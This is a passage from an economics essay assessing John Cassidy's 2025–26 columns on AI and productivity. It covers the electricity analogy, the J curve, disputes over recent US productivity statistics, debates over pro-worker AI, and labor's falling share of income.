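Cassidy wrote one sentence about electricity, saying that it spread slowly and didn't immediately lift productivity growth. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the best-known explanation for this delay and used it in 1990 to explain why computers were slow to raise productivity. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

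The reason was factory design. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and all the belts ran at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and run only the ones they needed. Most owners had to wait for a new building to do this, and managers and workers had to learn new ways of organizing production.

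Devine (1983) gives the adoption figures for the United States. Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and electric motors provided about 78% by 1929, forty-five years after their first use in a factory. TFP growth in American manufacturing also rose, from less than 1% a year for about three decades before the First World War to more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was not the only change in those years, and data on 108 British industries in the early 1930s show no clear link between electrification and surges in productivity.

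Electricity fits Cassidy's argument better than steam does, because its delay came mostly from the complementary investment he was writing about. But both technologies eventually succeeded. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) recall others that never met expectations, such as nuclear power, which was supposed to be too cheap to meter. They favor delay to explain AI's weak effect on productivity so far, but they also consider false hopes, mismeasurement, and the possibility that companies waste the gains competing for the same profits. A slow start is compatible with all of these explanations. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) accepts the comparison with electricity but gives equal weight to the computer-driven boom that began in the 1990s and faded after about ten years.

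### The J curve

Cassidy added that a new technology may even lower productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the J curve. Suppose a company's ten workers each produce $100 of goods an hour. The company buys an AI system and assigns two workers to prepare data, train colleagues and redesign procedures. The other eight keep making goods, but the disruption cuts their output to $90 an hour each. The company now produces $720 of goods an hour, or $72 per worker. Later, all ten go back to making goods and produce $115 an hour each.

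| Output per hour worked | Before | During the change | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As statisticians measure it | $100 | $72 | $115 |
| Including the uncounted investment | $100 | $92 | $115 |

Measured labor productivity falls by 28% during the change, but most of this is a statistical effect. The two reassigned workers are building something of lasting value, though statisticians generally don't count training and new procedures as output. If what the workers build is worth the $200 of goods they would otherwise have made, total output is $920 an hour, or $92 per worker, so the real loss is only 8%. Afterward, statisticians overstate TFP growth because some of the extra output comes from the earlier investment, which they never recorded as capital.

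For evidence, Cassidy turned to a study of American factories, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025). They worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey that asked plant managers about their use of AI in 2021. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same team reports that the survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI. The team scored each plant on how intensively it used AI and used three methods to compare the scores with the plants' performance.

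In the simplest analysis, plants one standard deviation higher on the AI score, a sizable difference, had about 1.3% lower TFP than plants of similar size, age, equipment and management. In another analysis, which followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, the same difference in AI use was associated with a performance loss of around 2%.

The third method gave a far larger loss. It relied on whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, assuming that this affects a plant's use of AI but not its productivity in other ways. The estimated loss was around 60 percentage points in the April 2025 version, which was current when Cassidy wrote, and 44% in the December version. McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% figure only to plants for which expertise decided whether to use AI intensively, about 3% of the sample. These plants were also less digitized than average,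 so the figure is a poor guide to the loss at a typical factory.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption rather than uncounted investment. Plants that used more AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. Older plants did worst, partly because they gave up practices that had worked, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures. The team estimates that giving up such practices explains roughly half of the older plants' TFP loss.

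The evidence for the upward part of the curve is weaker. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labor productivity over the next four years, but this comparison includes only firms that survived. The data also can't show when the gains first outweighed the losses.

According to Cassidy, the economists argued that American manufacturing might now be in the downward part of the AI J curve. But the survey data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, and concern tools such as machine vision and sales forecasting. The losses were also too small, and affected too few plants, to change national productivity much. If the 23% of plants that used AI were of average size and had each lost 2%, overall manufacturing productivity would have fallen by less than half a percent.

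Generative AI may follow a similar path. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J curve, arguing that companies adopted the tools before they had good ways to specify and check the code. This is plausible, but a company at the bottom of a J curve looks much like one whose investment has failed.

### Whether AI should take as long

Generative AI's providers build the data centers, so anyone with a computer and an internet connection can start using it the same day, without building railways or new factories. By Cassidy's figure, nearly half of workers were using AI tools less than three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took about thirty-five years to overtake steam in factories. On this view, steam and electricity are poor guides to how long AI will take to raise productivity.

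The comparison is less favorable to AI than it looks, because the electricity figure measures the share of the machinery's driving capacity that came from electric motors, while the AI figure includes anyone who uses AI at work, however little. A factory that installed electric lights in the 1880s would count as having adopted electricity by that looser standard. Specialized tools built into a company's operations more closely resemble the redesigned factory, and only 5% of the organizations in the MIT report had made them work.

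In *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) report that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, a pattern they did not find for robotics or specialized software. This suggests that companies still have organizational work to do, but changing procedures and software should take less time than replacing factories. The delay will probably be much shorter than electricity's, though we can't tell from the history how short it will be.

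### Cassidy's advice to investors

AI shares fell the week before Cassidy's column, when the MIT report was in the news. He thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might have caused the fall, rather than the report, by calling valuations "insane." In a column earlier in August, as Nvidia's market value reached $4.4 trillion, Cassidy had considered whether the AI boom was turning into a bubble and compared it with the dot-com years. He also cited Goldman Sachs analysts, who argued that strong profits justified the rise in technology shares.

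The J curve is good news for businesses as a group, since productivity eventually takes off, but it doesn't show which of them will benefit. Cassidy noted that many of the internet's biggest winners emerged only after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Facebook and Airbnb didn't exist at the time, and Google didn't go public until 2004. An investor in 1999 could have been right about the internet and still lost money by owning the wrong companies. Cassidy acknowledged that history might not repeat itself but concluded that investors still riding the AI boom "might be wise to cash in some more of their chips."

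## Productivity figures and Cassidy's views in 2026

American labor productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the bureau's first estimate of growth for the quarter alone, an annual rate of 3.6%. Output rose at a 3.7% rate and hours worked at 0.1%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

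Revisions to single quarters have been large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* lists the estimates from that release, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* has later ones for the end of 2025.

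| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2025, annual average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The quarterly figures are annual rates. The estimate for the whole of 2025 barely changed, which makes it a better guide than any single quarter's figure.

### The case that AI is already visible

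Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains from AI had begun to appear. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Revised figures had just shown that employers added far fewer jobs in 2025 than first reported, while GDP held up. He thought the economy was leaving the downward part of the J curve, in which companies invest in a new technology before it pays off.

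The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 turned out lower, at 2.1%, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. CME Group gives 3.0% for 2024, so growth slowed in the year when Brynjolfsson saw AI's effect emerging.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in a bet with Robert Gordon, who expects new inventions to raise productivity less than electricity and other inventions of its era did. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% so far, so Gordon needs it to average less than about 1% a year through the end of 2029. But the bet covers productivity growth from any cause, and nearly three of its ten years had passed before ChatGPT came out.

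Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, also sees signs of a lasting change, because businesses keep getting more output from roughly the same amount of labor. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with greater efficiency and better use of existing workers.

### The case that it is not

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, is undecided about AI's role. He dates the acceleration to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so he doubts that AI alone could have started it. Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI could still be contributing now, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

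Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more skeptical. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, this adjusted TFP grew by 0.07%, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%.

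Growth in labor productivity and adjusted TFP can differ this much because labor productivity also includes the effects of more equipment, better skills and more intensive use of staff and machines. If these add 1, 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points, labor productivity grows by 2.4% with no growth in adjusted TFP. Capital per hour can also rise without an investment boom. For example, a company that keeps buying computers at its usual pace but stops hiring ends up with more computers per hour of work.

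The San Francisco figure covers only one year, and estimates of TFP are volatile. Syverson says TFP has followed the same pattern as labor productivity, but he is describing the whole period since the pandemic and doesn't mention adjusting for how hard companies work their staff and machines. Both economists could be right if TFP rose after 2022 and then stalled. Uncounted investment in training and new procedures could also be lowering the measured figure.

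Luck also compares the current period with the 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. This time, output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013–19, while growth in labor input has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. He thinks this looks more like the recovery after the 2009 recession, when companies produced more without rehiring. The quiet years before the internet boom, from 1987 to 1995, also differed from the current period because hours were still rising.

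But a labor-saving technology would also produce steady output with less labor. Luck acknowledges this and answers that growth in capital has slowed too, which would be odd if companies were investing heavily in machines to replace workers. This answer is reasonable for factory robots but weaker for generative AI, which a company can rent by the month from a provider that owns the data centers.

His evidence from individual industries is stronger. He tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022, or where productivity sped up through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2020 and 2021, while waiting for demand to recover, did predict the slowdown in hours. On this account, companies have been working off that surplus, and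 the productivity gains will end when they finish. The explanation fits 2022 to 2024 well, but it becomes harder to believe with each additional year of growth above 2%.

Syverson made a similar comparison with data through 2025. Sectors that used more AI had a bigger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which sped up a lot despite using little AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is bad statistical practice. He also measures the pickup from 2019, so some of it came before generative AI.

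Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Few executives could detect a gain that small in their own accounts, so the survey is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

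The dispute matters for the federal budget. In February 2026, according to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast for the first time. Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the part of the acceleration that came from slower growth in hours reversed completely.

### Why data centers raise GDP first

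AI can also add to GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Statisticians count a data center as investment while it is being built, whether or not customers later find the AI useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. Imports aren't American production, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The construction crews also add to hours worked, so output per hour may hardly change.

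Once a data center opens, it adds to the country's capital per hour worked, which can raise labor productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if the economy produces more from the same labor and capital, for example because a law firm drafts more contracts with the same staff and the same spending on computing. By 2025, Syverson writes, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment figures. Strong GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is helping the companies that use it.

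### How the August 2025 column has aged

Cassidy's comparison with the Solow paradox fits the productivity figures less well than it seemed to. By the time of his column, productivity had been growing at about 2.2% a year for three years. Solow was puzzled by how little productivity was growing, whereas economists now disagree about what caused the growth. But Cassidy had asked mainly about profits, and the executives' answers still support him on that question.

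The lawyer's complaint about a chatbot that forgot clients' preferences is now the most outdated. Leading chatbots can remember such details between conversations, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If forgetful tools had been the main obstacle, productivity gains should be spreading quickly by now. The survey of executives suggests that companies' own procedures, another of Cassidy's explanations, were at least as big an obstacle.

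Cassidy was also right that AI would have little immediate use in much of the economy. Syverson puts construction, hotels and restaurants among the sectors that use it least. Manufacturing, which Cassidy thought might be in the downward part of the J curve, is still weak. Its productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Times of Oman. However, productivity was already a problem in American manufacturing long before the sector began using AI.

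Cassidy's advice to investors to sell some of their shares has cost money so far. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, closed at about 21,450 on the day of the column. It reached a record nearly 30% higher in October 2026, then fell sharply. Xinhua (2026) reported a close of 24,187 on December 4, still about 13% above its level when he wrote. Someone who sold on the day of the column and earned 4% a year on the cash would have made about 5% by then. Cassidy recommended selling only some shares and didn't say when prices would fall, so a further drop could still prove him right.

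### "Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?"

In 2026 Cassidy wrote more about who would get the gains from AI than about when they would arrive. His January 12 column was titled "The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance." According to a student's summary on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), an Eastern Michigan University course website, he argued that AI could concentrate income in corporations if it replaces human labor, reducing jobs and wages.

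"Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?" followed on March 2 and drew on work by Daron Acemoglu and two MIT colleagues. Acemoglu's forecast for growth from AI is among the lowest. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want companies and governments to favor AI that adds to what workers can do. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) quotes their definition of pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable." The blog's author contrasts the job of telephone switchboard operator, which machines took over entirely, with his own, in which the internet lets him check many more of the articles that authors cite.

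According to another student's summary on the course website, Cassidy contrasted such tools with "so-so automation," such as customer service bots that frustrate callers. Economists use the term for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but saves little money. Suppose a call costs a company $5 when a person answers it and $4.50 when a bot does. The company saves 50 cents, while workers lose $5 of pay. If the bot cost 50 cents, workers would lose the same $5, but the company would save $4.50. It could then cut prices, leaving customers more to spend on things that other people make. So AI that only slightly raises productivity can be worse for workers as a group than AI that raises it a lot.

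In *WTF is Pro-Worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans shares the aim of a more equal economy but objects to the whole idea of pro-worker AI. He says he doesn't know what it is and, after reading the paper, doubts that anyone does. The 2023 customer-support study shows the difficulty. The AI assistant helped novices far more than veterans, which made the novices' work more valuable but may also have made the veterans' expertise less scarce, and therefore worth less to an employer.

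*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments probably could not steer AI even with a clear definition of "pro-worker," because AI's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses. This is a serious problem for the proposal because the same model can suggest replies to a support agent or take over the agent's job, and the employer makes that choice long after the developer has finished the model. Governments can still influence the choice, for instance by taxing labor and equipment more equally, but this would change how companies use AI more than how developers design it.

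### Engels' pause

Cassidy's worry about wages has a historical basis. In *Capitalism and Its Critics*, a December 2025 interview with EconoFact, he described how wages failed to keep up with rising productivity during the first fifty years of Britain's Industrial Revolution. Historians call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named it, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

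Cassidy thinks Marx and Engels had good evidence for their view that capitalism kept workers poor, but were wrong to expect this to continue. Wages rose later in the nineteenth century as demand for labor grew and workers formed unions. Governments also passed laws on factory conditions and, beginning with Bismarck's Germany, introduced social insurance. In his account, higher productivity made higher wages possible, but workers needed bargaining power to get them.

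American pay is now lagging productivity as well. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0% after inflation, according to Times of Oman, less than half as much as productivity. Using different price indexes for pay and output may explain part of that gap. But labor's share of income, which doesn't depend on price indexes, has also fallen, to 53.0% of nonfarm business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a Commerce Department measure that covers the whole economy. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income.

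In his April 2026 interview with EconoFact, Cassidy said labor's share had fallen from about 65% to below 50% in twenty years. This overstates the fall, apparently because he mixed the two measures, since the one for nonfarm business has never been below 50%. The share did fall, but the decline started long before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't be its main cause.

### Jobs and politics

Cassidy expects significant but not massive job losses. He told EconoFact in April that professionals were more exposed than manual workers, because robotics had advanced less than language models. He said electricians, care workers and car mechanics might keep their jobs while lawyers and journalists became the new Luddites. CJSW's *Alternative Radio* (2026) carries a gloomier description of "AI & the Crisis of Capitalism," a talk he had recorded on April 10, with warnings of mass layoffs and a global economic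 crisis. That description is the broadcaster's, and Cassidy was more cautious in the interview.

The evidence so far supports caution. Syverson finds that AI had remarkably little effect on employment in its first few years of use. Earlier technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and the economy absorbed the displaced workers. He thinks the economy might not be able to absorb them if AI raised productivity growth by 5 to 10 points a year, as some enthusiasts predict, but nothing close to that has happened.

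If the enthusiasts are right, Cassidy expects voters to respond. Today's professionals can vote, whereas most of the northern towns where the Luddites lived had no members of Parliament. He told EconoFact in December 2025 that he could easily imagine a presidential candidate campaigning for control of AI in 2028. In April he considered what would happen if labor's share of income fell toward 40% or even 30%. He thought a democracy would find some way to spread the income, perhaps through a universal basic income or a public investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. He was wary of predicting which approach it would choose or when.
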